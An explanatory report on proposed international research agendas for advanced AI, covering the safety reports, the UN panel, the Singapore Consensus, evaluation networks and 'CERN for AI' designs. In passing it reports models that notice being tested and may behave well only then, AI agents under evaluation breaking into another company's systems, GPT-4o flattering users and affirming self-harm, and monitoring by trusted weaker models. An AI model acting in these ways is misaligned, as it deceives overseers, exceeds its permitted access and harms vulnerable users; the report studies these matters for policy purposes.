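# What an international research agenda on advanced AI could cover, and how it would be chosen and paid for

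## What a shared research agenda is and who sets one now

An international research agenda on advanced AI is a statement in which countries, or scientists from several countries, agree on the questions worth studying about the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their likely successors. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, producing images and answering scientific questions. Scientists and governments have proposed joint research on advanced AI since at least 2017, usually together with an institution to carry it out. Some proposals would limit joint work to making AI safe, while others would have countries build advanced systems together or spend the money on science and public services. Some critics doubt that countries should have a single agenda.

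Suppose twenty governments set up a new body to do this research. Its scientists could design tests for dangerous abilities, study how to keep AI systems under human control, train a large model of their own, or make tools for clinics and farms that commercial developers serve badly. The budget would not cover all of this, and training a large model might use it up. The members would also want different things. A government with leading AI companies at home has little reason to help pay for another model, while one without large data centres may care most about access to them. When the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) announced a public debate on the subject, it listed as open questions whether to train frontier systems (those at the leading edge), develop socially useful applications or do fundamental research, and whether to work in one facility, across a network or through a shared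 fund.

### Assessment, agenda and programme

Governments could found a scientific assessment, a research agenda or a research programme. A scientific assessment, such as the *International AI Safety Report* (second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reviews what researchers already know and commissions no new work. A research agenda states what people should study next, but it need not come with funding or assign work. In the Singapore Consensus of 2025, for example, researchers from several countries listed priorities for AI safety. A research programme is an agenda with a budget, assigned teams and a way of deciding which work continues.

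The clearest international programme on advanced AI is EFAI, a joint European laboratory that the French president's office announced on 2 December 2026 in *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Seven European countries back it, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), and it will be a non-profit that combines computing time on public machines with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives a total of more than €1 billion in initial funding, and the difference may be the value of the public computing time. The laboratory will work on frontier models, partly to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. It should open in the second quarter of 2027, so it has no results yet.

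### The two international assessments

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and then an advisory panel, senior researchers and representatives of industry and civil society comment. The panel consists of nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies.

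The nominees give only technical feedback. The writers keep full discretion over the text, summarise evidence and make no specific policy recommendations. For 2026 they narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped topics the 2025 edition had covered, such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. Bengio and colleagues explain that this was partly to complement a second assessment that was just starting at the United Nations.

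That second body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Its remit excludes military AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at a launch event that the panel should help the world "separate fact from fakes, and science from slop" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

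The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. The report covers seven domains, including the science of AI, the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027. According to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report is tied to a second meeting of governments in New York that May. The panel can also publish short briefs between reports. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first brief, on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

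This is fast for such a body. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the panel with its climate counterpart, the IPCC, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The IPCC takes six to seven years per cycle of reports, and governments help to define its questions and approve its summaries. The AI panel reports every year and involves governments less, so its work gets less scrutiny, particularly the briefs.

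Neither body commissions research, because governments didn't give them the job or the money. The General Assembly asked the UN panel for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It told the Secretary-General to find staff support within existing resources, and invited voluntary contributions to help the panel function, for instance by paying for travel. Its resolution mentions conducting research only once, where it encourages UN agencies to help countries build their AI skills within the agencies' existing budgets. A panel that also awarded grants would soon be judging its own projects, which is a good reason to keep assessment separate from funding.

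But an assessment can only summarise studies that somebody chose to fund. Oweke points out that industry funds much of AI research, which tilts the field toward commercial applications and away from the study of effects on society. Chatham House, a London policy institute, judged in 2024 that company research had far outpaced what the public sector could do. It found no single global institution that promoted or carried out research into safer AI, only national safety institutes that had begun to sign agreements with one another. Companies therefore now set most of the research agenda for advanced AI, and governments add to it country by country.

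### How far countries can commit themselves

Countries that want to change this can go about it at four levels of commitment.

- A published list of priorities. Scientists or officials agree on topics, and each country and each funder decides whether to act on them.
- Separately funded national work on agreed topics. Every government pays its own institutes, which divide up the questions or compare their results.
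- A pooled fund. Members pay into one budget, and a common committee awards grants to teams that stay in their own universities and institutes.
- A joint laboratory. Members pay for shared staff and equipment under one management, often on one site.

A government gives up more control at each level. A published list commits it to nothing. If it funds its own work on an agreed topic, it can drop the topic at the next budget. If it pays into a pooled fund, its money may support research in another country that it would not have chosen. A joint laboratory also commits it for longer, because the staff and equipment still have to be paid for after the ministers who agreed to them have left office.

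Scientists can share an agenda without working together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses "coordination" for parties that acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals "independently and in parallel". It uses "collaboration" for parties that pursue shared goals jointly, and "cooperation" for both. Its example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed a shared intent to guide AI for good but undertook no joint work. Its example of collaboration is a joint test of a system by the American and British AI safety institutes. Scholars define these terms differently, as the paper acknowledges.

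A published list is coordination and a joint laboratory is collaboration, but the levels in between can be either. The American and British institutes collaborated without a common budget, while the winners of grants from a pooled fund might never meet. Countries that distrust one another's spending can therefore do a good deal of joint science with little joint money.

The usual argument for pooling money is cost. Bucknall and colleagues note that even rival states share resources when a technology is too expensive for any one of them, and they cite the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. But they also report that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies are on track to overtake it.

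### CERN and the "CERN for AI"

AI proposals invoke CERN, the European centre for particle physics near Geneva, more often than any other joint laboratory. After the Second World War, European science was no longer world-class, and scientists including Niels Bohr and Edoardo Amaldi imagined a laboratory that would unite the continent's physicists and let their countries share the rising cost of equipment, according to CERN's *Origins*. They also wanted to stop researchers leaving for America, according to CERN's *Where did it all begin?*. The French physicist Louis de Broglie made the first official proposal in 1949, eleven countries set up a provisional council in early 1952, and the permanent organisation followed in 1954. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A council runs CERN. Each member state sends two delegates, one representing its government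 and one its scientists, and has one vote, whatever its contribution to the budget. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but in practice the council seeks near-unanimity, as CERN's *Our Governance* explains.

According to CERN, its provisional council met in Amsterdam in October 1952, chose Geneva as the site and decided to build a proton synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. That decision fixed much of the research agenda, because an accelerator has little use outside particle physics. AI has no equivalent, because the same cluster of chips can be used for safety tests, model training or crop science. Governments could pay for a cluster and still have to agree on how to use it.

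The phrase "CERN for AI" goes back to Gary Marcus, then a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. In June 2017 he told the AI for Good summit in Geneva that the field was much further from human-like intelligence than many people believed, and that progress would probably need a huge collaboration across disciplines. TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017) quotes him as saying of CERN, "Maybe we need to have a model like that for AI." An official of the World Food Programme asked who would pay, according to Kenny's *Panellists At UN* (2017). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that such an institution would not need immense spending on equipment, and Marcus agreed. That is no longer true for work at the frontier. Bengio and colleagues put the data-centre investments that AI developers have announced at hundreds of billions of dollars. An institution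 that only studied other people's models could still spend far less.

Marcus wanted the new institution to make AI more capable. New Savanna's *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm* (2017) quotes an essay he wrote that July, in which he argued that academic laboratories were too small to bring together the range of talent needed and that industrial ones focused too much on short-term results. He proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, with the result as a public good. Companies have since built systems that read very well, which counts against his view of industry. But they own the results, as he feared they would.

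Others then used the phrase to mean different things. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, adopted it in 2018, and its *CERN for AI* proposes publicly owned computing infrastructure together with advanced research and early-stage development. In 2024 Chatham House listed Marcus himself and Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, among those who wanted such a body for safety research. GCSP adds that an EU scheme for public investment in AI and a Swiss-led computing network have also relied on the comparison. So when a government says it supports a "CERN for AI", it is still largely unclear what it would fund.

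### Where the proposals divide

Advocates of a narrow agenda would limit joint work to safety and measurement. As Chatham House presents their case, profit-driven companies may undersupply things everyone could use, such as benchmarks and auditing tools. Others want countries to build advanced AI jointly. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out an institutional blueprint. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, goes further and proposes merging the existing frontier efforts into one highly secure project. Supporters of a broad agenda would put science and public benefit first. They can cite a recent brief from the UN panel. According to the summary in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, and specialised tools have already brought documented gains in health and agriculture.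 Sceptics reject a single agenda, and some want governments to write rules before they fund research. Chatham House is sympathetic to a CERN for AI but allows that it might prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary".

Part of this dispute is about values, and evidence can't settle how much a country should care about crop yields compared with the loss of human control over AI. But each position also rests on claims that evidence can test. A short list of joint priorities makes most sense if AI specialists broadly agree on what comes first. A pooled budget is attractive if established scientific bodies choose projects on merit, and much less so if members mainly compete to get their money back in contracts. Any plan that includes both the United States and China needs topics that rivals can study together without giving each other an advantage. Building advanced AI jointly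 is worth the cost only if a public programme can keep up with companies that spend far more and decide far faster.

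## The case for limiting the agenda to safety and measurement

A narrow agenda would limit funding to research that makes AI systems more trustworthy or measures what they can do, and leave it to others to make the systems more powerful. Its supporters argue that everyone benefits from safety knowledge, that companies produce too little of it, and that competitors lose little by sharing it. These claims are stronger for some safety topics than for others, so the case for a narrow agenda depends on which topics it includes.

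### Safety knowledge as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can stop others from using it. A stable climate is a common example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, ask how well AI safety fits this definition. The inputs to safety research don't fit, because computing power, money and specialists' time are scarce and whoever controls them can withhold them. But the knowledge the research produces often does fit. If researchers in Seoul find a better way to test whether a model would help someone grow a dangerous virus, researchers in Nairobi can use the same method the next day without depriving those in Seoul of it.

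A company that funds such research pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to competitors' customers and to people who use no AI. It will therefore tend to stop while further research would still be worth the money to the world as a whole. Governments are similarly tempted to let others pay. Blomquist and colleagues add that a state may hold back on safety because it fears that a rival will put the same money into offensive capabilities. If both reason this way, both end up worse off. A joint budget helps with free-riding, because each member can pay on condition that the others do, but it does much less to reduce the mistrust.

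The shortfall probably varies by topic, though. More than 100 researchers and officials contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a list of research topics. It describes doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human oversight. A company that removes those doubts will sell more agents, so it has good reason to pay for the research itself. It is harder to see who would profit from making a freely downloadable model resist retraining for weapons work, so a joint budget would add most on topics like that one.

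Competitors can also share work on some topics without giving up much. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but work together on safety information, and the 2026 Consensus says that AI developers could do the same. One of its examples is a filter that removes child sexual abuse material and instructions for biological weapons from training data. A developer that gives its filter away loses little, since no competitor gains by training on such material. Another example is a shared record of incidents, like the accident data that aircraft makers pool. Developers also have a selfish motive to share, because a bad accident at one company can turn the public against all of them. The argument is weaker for safety research that also makes systems more capable, because developers will be less willing to share it with rivals.

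Public goods differ in what it takes to supply them, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, and this affects how a fund should spend its money. Once one team discovers a method for proving that a system is safe, everyone can use it, so it makes sense to fund the strongest teams wherever they are. Basic safety monitoring is more like disease surveillance, where an outbreak in the least prepared country threatens the rest, so money for it should go to countries with little capacity. Even a fund that paid only for safety would have to decide how much to spend on each kind of work.

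The same paper describes several ways the idea could backfire. If safety becomes everybody's job, the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems may feel less responsible for it. Companies may invest less if governments expect them to give the results away. Poorer countries may worry that safety requirements will slow their development, as they worried about limits on emissions. The paper also lists a strength of the idea, which is that a large state may have enough at stake to pay for safety whatever others do, and this could benefit everyone. But great powers that act alone may also race each other, which would undo part of the gain.

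### How the Singapore Consensus came about

The fullest list of topics for a narrow agenda comes from Singapore, which has twice brought AI scientists together to write one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting on 26 April 2025, with participants from 11 countries. A planning committee of eight prepared the draft, drawing on the first *International AI Safety Report* and about a dozen existing statements of research priorities, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British and American governments.

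The 2026 edition updates that text and again starts from the *International AI Safety Report* and recent statements of priorities. The draft went to a steering committee of 14 and to everyone taking part in a second meeting, held on 18 and 19 May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. After several rounds of revision based on written and spoken comments, the final text came out in July.

The steering committee includes Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Stuart Russell. Four members work at Chinese universities or research institutes, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Another member, Chris Meserole, comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies. The wider list of contributors includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group.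 It also includes people from the British, Japanese and Korean government AI institutes, but nobody from the US federal government.

The contributors covered only technical research on general-purpose AI, aiming to make it "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". They left out research on AI policy and on narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The boundary between technical and policy research is not always clear. The last part of the 2026 Consensus proposes work on institutions for AI agents, such as contracts and reputation systems that would give agents a reason to behave well, and economists and lawyers would do much of this work.

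### The four areas and what changed

The 2026 Consensus sorts its topics by stage in the life of an AI system. Researchers assess the risk, developers build the system, someone keeps it under control while it runs, and society prepares for cases in which all this fails.

Risk assessment covers ways of measuring how likely and how severe a harm would be. A pressing question is how to test a model that can detect when it is being tested, since it could pass by behaving well only during tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, found that the output of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. The contributors suggest removing the cues that give a test away and watching for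 suspicious behaviour during it, but they don't know how reliably future systems will detect even well-designed tests.

The development area is about building systems that do what their designers specify, and checking that they do. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, pose one of the hardest problems here, because a user can retrain the model until its safeguards are gone. The contributors cite work by O'Brien and colleagues, who removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to being taught that material as models whose developers added safeguards only after the main training. Methods that try to make a finished model "unlearn" something have held up for only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. It is still unclear which kinds of knowledge developers can keep out by filtering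 training data, or how to filter well at scale.

Control means monitoring a running system and stepping in when it misbehaves. Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, including in their own safety tests, and the contributors want to know how to verify the supervisor. One approach is to have a weaker but more trusted model monitor a stronger one, with humans doing part of the work. Another is to have two strong models argue opposite sides before a judge, though this may not work for systems far more capable than people. The contributors note that better supervision could also help developers build systems that no human can reliably monitor, and they warn against presenting work as safety research when it adds nothing to safety.

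Research on societal resilience covers what happens outside the AI system. One question is how operators of critical infrastructure can repair software flaws as fast as attackers with AI can find them. The 2026 Consensus reports that new models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Other resilience topics include screening orders for synthetic DNA, shared incident reporting, and identity credentials that would let someone trace an agent's actions to a responsible party.

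In the 2025 edition, resilience was the last subsection under control. The contributors then made it a separate area because the past year's incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also moved into it the monitoring of how AI spreads and who uses it. This is the biggest substantive change between the editions, and it stretches the narrow agenda by including work such as screening DNA orders, a biosecurity measure that would be worth taking even if no AI company existed.

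The 2026 edition also adds a guide for policymakers, which groups the topics under seven problems, including cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, including that an agent should have only the access it needs and that people should be able to interrupt it. The 2026 table of contents no longer has the 2025 edition's heading for metrology, the science of making measurements precise and repeatable.

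### What the contributors agreed to

The 2026 Consensus does not rank its 21 numbered topics, which span the four areas, so a fund that could afford only five could not use the text to choose them. It also has no budget, cost or staffing estimates, or timetable. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the Singapore Conference on AI's web page on the first edition, a key goal of the 2025 meeting was "identifying and prioritising" research areas. The 2026 text calls itself a "prioritised research agenda", but its conclusion concedes that the contributors do not all agree on how to order the objectives.

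It does contain hints that a funder could start from. The contributors write that better tests of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months. They are unsure how much practical value interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) has, and they judge that methods for proving a system safe are not yet practical for the most advanced models. They consider the science on sexual deepfakes of children fairly mature, and see the bottleneck as getting companies to adopt common standards. A funder that followed these remarks would put money into testing and be more selective about funding work on safety proofs. But the contributors never weigh one topic against another, and some would presumably object to that ordering.

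The word "consensus" also overstates what the process could show. Everyone contributed in an individual capacity, so listing an OpenAI or Huawei employee does not commit either company to anything. The document reports no vote and no dissents. Some agreement was to be expected, because people who travel to a conference on AI safety are likely to think it deserves more research, and the organisers wanted the first edition to "demonstrate substantial consensus". The contributors also acknowledge that the work was limited because they wrote in English and came from only some parts of the world.

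The safest reading is that a broad group of specialists, including employees of competing American and Chinese companies, accepted that all these topics belong on the list. A ministry that wants to fund work on tamper-resistant models can still cite the text as evidence that the problem matters to more than one country or company. A survey would be a better way than a jointly written document to find out how far specialists agree on what should come first.

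### The network that dropped "safety"

Some governments have agreed on the even narrower goal of improving how they measure AI. In November 2024, ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects the group's "evolving priorities". It also stresses that public trust helps people adopt AI.

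The American government describes the purpose differently. Its representative in the network is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the centre takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for US interests there. China is not a member. The network is therefore hardly neutral, but measurement suits members who want different things. A government that worries about loss of control needs good tests, and so does one that only wants to know which model to buy. This may be why the United States has stayed in the network.

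Members have done some practical work together, such as the joint American and British test of a system, but most of what the network has published is about method. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute), lists eight points of agreement that the network set out in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, check the records of what the model did for signs that something went wrong, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili.

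Few scientists would dispute any of this, and NIST calls the consensus "preliminary". Common methods are still useful in practice. If the Japanese and Canadian institutes test the same model and get different scores, they need to know whether the model changed or only the way they questioned it. The network also published five questions it had not settled. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that by July three members had written papers on three of them.

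| Open question, February 2026 | Member's paper, by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should a test start from a theory of how the thing measured could cause harm? | None listed |
| What should evaluators prioritise when resources are short? | France: begin with the decision that the result will inform, and run light tests before deep ones |
| What should evaluators publish? | Canada: as much as possible, but withhold details such as weapons-related test data and ways around safeguards |
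| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed |
| How should evaluators test whole systems, and not only the models inside them? | Singapore: build realistic test environments and combine automated with human grading |

Each paper gives one institute's view, so the network as a whole may not have settled the matter. Members' purposes also differ most on the question about theories of harm. A safety institute has to ask what could go wrong in order to decide which abilities to test first, whereas a score on a public benchmark, or standard test, can help a buyer choose a model without anyone asking that question.

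The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, twenty months after the network began. The document is for outside organisations that test models on behalf of businesses and governments. It covers automated evaluation, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers.

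Suppose a health ministry hires a firm to find out which of three models answers medical questions best. Under the guidance, the firm first writes down what the result is for and exactly what it means by "medical questions". It then looks for an existing benchmark that measures this. It should avoid benchmarks on which all three models score near the top, since those would not show which is best. It should also avoid benchmarks whose questions the models may have seen in training. The firm grades all three models by the same criteria. It may word the questions differently for each model, because a poorly chosen prompt can hide what a model can do, and it records every change. Finally, it compares the automatic grades with human ones on a sample of answers.

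The guidance acknowledges a drawback of this approach, that evaluators who automate their grading may come to favor whatever a machine can score easily. It doesn't cover how to build new tests or interpret results. It also leaves out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), tests of what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and studies of how much AI helps a person carry out a task. It discusses AI agents only briefly.

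Those exclusions cover much of what the 2026 Consensus treats as urgent. A model's biological risk depends on how much it helps a would-be attacker, and the risk of losing control of it depends partly on its tendencies. Governments have so far agreed most readily on the parts of evaluation where least is at stake. Starting there may be a sensible way to build trust, and the network plans to turn to agents next. But models are improving quickly, and guidance that takes twenty months to produce may describe tests that no longer suit the latest models.

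### A joint laboratory for safety

The network leaves each member to do its own research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a more ambitious version of the narrow agenda, called an AI Safety Project. It would be an institution on the scale of CERN or ITER, with a lot of computing power and its own engineers, where leading specialists would work on making advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse. It would get access to the most advanced models through agreements with the companies that build them. Several contributors to the paper worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew what such agreements would require of a company.

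Unlike CERN, the project would not have to belong to governments. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments to start it with AI companies and civil society groups, because countries perceive AI risk differently and some would have to begin before others. Membership should widen later, so that developers elsewhere recognise the research and use it. The project would publish its safety findings. Members could jointly own any commercially valuable results or license them cheaply, which would give other countries a reason to join.

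The case for a laboratory over a list or a network is that it could take on projects too large for one institute and focus on a few critical questions. Its prestige might also attract scientists who would otherwise work on something else. But safety researchers may do their best work close to the people who build the systems, and a company that loses its safety team to the laboratory may build less safe products. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could hold posts at both the laboratory and a company.

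Companies may also refuse to open their models to outsiders who could copy them, but outsiders can develop tests and look for weaknesses with the same access that paying customers have. Interpretability research requires a model's weights, though Ho and colleagues point out that an older model may be enough. Access to weights has probably become easier since 2023. The 2026 Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to twelve months, so a public laboratory could study fairly recent models without a company's permission. It would still need permission to find out how companies use their newest models internally, which the Consensus describes as a growing source of risk.

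Ho and colleagues did not estimate the project's cost, and they were unsure whether it would be the best way to make progress. The cost would depend mostly on how much computing the project needed. The project would avoid the expense of training a frontier model, which is a large part of the narrow agenda's appeal to finance ministries.

### Harms that appear only in use

One objection is that technical researchers look for danger in the wrong place. Some of the worst recent harms came from how people used a system over weeks or months, and a laboratory test would have had little chance of catching them. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests reportedly missed that its model GPT-4o had become excessively flattering, and the model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Other harms come from people who use a system to hurt others. UNICEF reported in 2026 that 1.2 million children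 across 11 countries had disclosed that someone had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year.

Supporters of a narrow agenda can answer that it could include research on AI in use. The 2026 Consensus lists several methods. In an "uplift study", researchers give two groups the same task, give only one group an AI system, and compare how well they do. A company can release a product to a small group first and watch for side effects before releasing it more widely, as drug developers do in clinical trials. Researchers can also learn from what users say in public. A study by Dai and colleagues, which the Consensus cites, analysed posts on a large internet forum about ChatGPT and found that discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. A public body with that analysis could have warned people earlier.

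So the objection counts against the narrowest agenda, though not against every narrow one, because a government that funded only automated tests of models would learn almost nothing about emotional dependence. It also applies to the balance of current work. The 2026 Consensus says that researchers greatly under-emphasise the effects of AI on society, partly because those effects are so hard to study. An international fund could correct this by reserving money for long studies of real users, which companies have little incentive to publish if the results are bad.

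Research on use also has a limit, because for some harms researchers already know what to do. The contributors observe that some prominent incidents of the past year were of kinds that specialists had predicted, and had known how to mitigate, for years. Market incentives were not enough to make companies act. This complicates the argument that companies undersupply safety, because in these cases companies had failed to use existing knowledge. A joint programme could study why companies fail to apply safeguards, as the contributors propose, but it would have no power to make them do so.

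## The case for building advanced AI together

Some researchers want countries to develop advanced AI jointly as well as study it. One reason is that a public body that trained its own models could build in known safeguards without waiting for a company to do so. They argue that testing alone cannot make a system trustworthy, because developers make the most important choices earlier, when they design and train it. They add that no mid-sized country can afford to do this work alone.

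### From testing to building

*CERN for AI: The EU's seat at the table* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, makes a detailed case for building advanced AI together. It describes trustworthy AI as an unsolved scientific problem. Developers can't explain most of what happens inside today's models, so a test shows only how a model behaved in the cases tried. Scientists would have to invent systems that people can understand or limit in advance, and any single attempt may fail. Juijn and colleagues think companies are badly placed to take that risk and mostly copy one another's methods.

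They therefore propose that Europe run three to ten research programmes at once, each on a neglected approach. One might combine neural networks with formal reasoning, while another might look for mathematical proof that a system will stay within set limits. They advise against trying to beat American companies at current methods, because those companies have better infrastructure and years of unpublished know-how.

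Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis warn in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) that a model may improve so rapidly during training that an audit of the finished model would come too late. They want an institution that watches training closely and can stop it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

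The Singapore Consensus also lists safer design among its topics, and much of that research can begin on small systems, so the points above don't prove that a public body must train large models. The argument for joint building is mostly about the later stages of research. Juijn and colleagues expect that any promising method will need a great deal of computing power before it produces a competitive model. They also say that academics have left for companies largely because universities can't offer them that power.

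Building advanced AI is a matter for several countries because of its cost. In 2024 the EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 specialised AI chips in total, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. Sixteen EU countries were already training language models together, but on a total budget of less than €100 million, which Juijn and colleagues considered far too little. They concluded that competing in large general-purpose models would cost more than any one European government or company could pay. The funding announced for EFAI is roughly a thirtieth of the €30–35 billion they estimated for the first three years.

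### The Centre for Future Generations blueprint

In 2025 Petropoulos and colleagues used this argument to design an institution that would "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up applications that benefit society. It would choose ambitious programmes that universities and companies were unlikely to attempt. The researchers would consider the money well spent even if only one programme in ten met its goal. The programmes fall into four groups.

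- Foundational programmes would study how AI systems work and how to make them reliable, for example by designing networks with provable limits on their outputs.
- Scaling programmes would apply the successful methods to large systems, such as a general-purpose model for sectors where accountability is critical.
- Applied programmes would make finished tools. One example is software that could balance a continent's power grid when all the electricity comes from renewable sources.
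- Hardware programmes would develop equipment, including tamper-resistant chip features that help to verify how people use the chips.

At least a quarter of the spending on computing and staff would go to foundational work, because Petropoulos and colleagues expect that money would otherwise go increasingly to quick results. That minimum is low for an institution whose mission starts with science, since its leaders could meet it and still run what is mainly a European AI developer.

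The method of choosing projects comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives programme directors money and a lot of freedom. For example, a computer scientist who wanted to design a network with provable limits would spend three months refining the plan with a panel of independent experts, and would have to state what resources it needed and how to measure success. The institution's leaders would then decide, based on the panel's recommendation. If they approved the plan, the scientist would become a programme director and could award grants, set challenges and choose partners over five to seven years.

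Directors would therefore largely decide which projects to start within their programmes. It is less clear who would stop a failing programme. Outside reviewers would check progress at agreed points, and the panel would advise the head of research, but Petropoulos and colleagues mention only one ground for ending a programme, which is hiding information without a security reason. A plan that can tolerate nine failures in ten needs a firmer rule for stopping programmes, or the failures will use up money that better programmes could have had.

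Outside universities, institutes and companies would carry out many of the programmes. Others would use in-house teams, either because people need to work together for years, as they do when training a large model, or because the results could be dangerous. Research on AI for cyber defence, for instance, could also help an attacker. The split also has a political advantage, because many countries could host outside research while the most sensitive work stayed at one secure site.

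Member governments would control the institution through a board with one representative each. Unlike at CERN, votes would depend partly on how much a country had invested. The board would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions to scale up or release a model, but would stay out of daily business. Petropoulos and colleagues fear that governments with a lot of influence over programme funding would favour their own industries. Two boards of independent experts would advise the governments. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the work still served its purpose and publish some of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on when to scale up a programme and how widely to release a model.

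The founders would be countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would have a vote and access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less, and could use cloud products and join low-risk research. A member that passed on technology without permission could lose its vote, access or membership. The European Commission's first step, a pilot called RAISE, is about AI for science and is much less ambitious.

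### Wider and narrower projects

Other proposals for joint development differ mainly in how much of the work they would take over from companies. The Frontier AI Collaborative proposed by Ho and colleagues would be a partnership of governments and companies, based partly on Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poorer countries. It might not train any models itself, but could buy access to existing ones or pay developers to make models that work in neglected languages. It might also offer safe AI to countries that accepted rules on AI development. Ho and colleagues were unsure that the Collaborative would be a good way to help poorer countries, which often lack the infrastructure and training to use AI. They also noted that an organisation set up to spread powerful technology would struggle to keep it from people who would misuse it.

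Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, proposes merging the leading companies' most advanced work in stages. Companies and governments would first secure chips and data centres, because thieves could otherwise steal whatever the partners pooled. They would then pool their safety research and agree on how much risk to accept. They would wait until then to combine computing power and trade secrets to build systems far more intelligent than people. Finally, they would distribute the benefits, including weaker versions of those systems, around the world. The project could start small, with one company committing 1% of its computing power and a rival matching it, and the shares could then rise.

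Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a consortium, MAGIC, that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would make cloud providers block any outside training run above a set amount of computation. The suggested threshold was 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of what Juijn and colleagues give for GPT-4, so the rule would have outlawed training GPT-4, which was already on sale. MAGIC would start with models at roughly GPT-4's level, try to make them provably safe, and pause if it failed. Hausenloy and colleagues did not discuss whether governments could be persuaded to agree to this. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the same consortium with a global cap on computing power.

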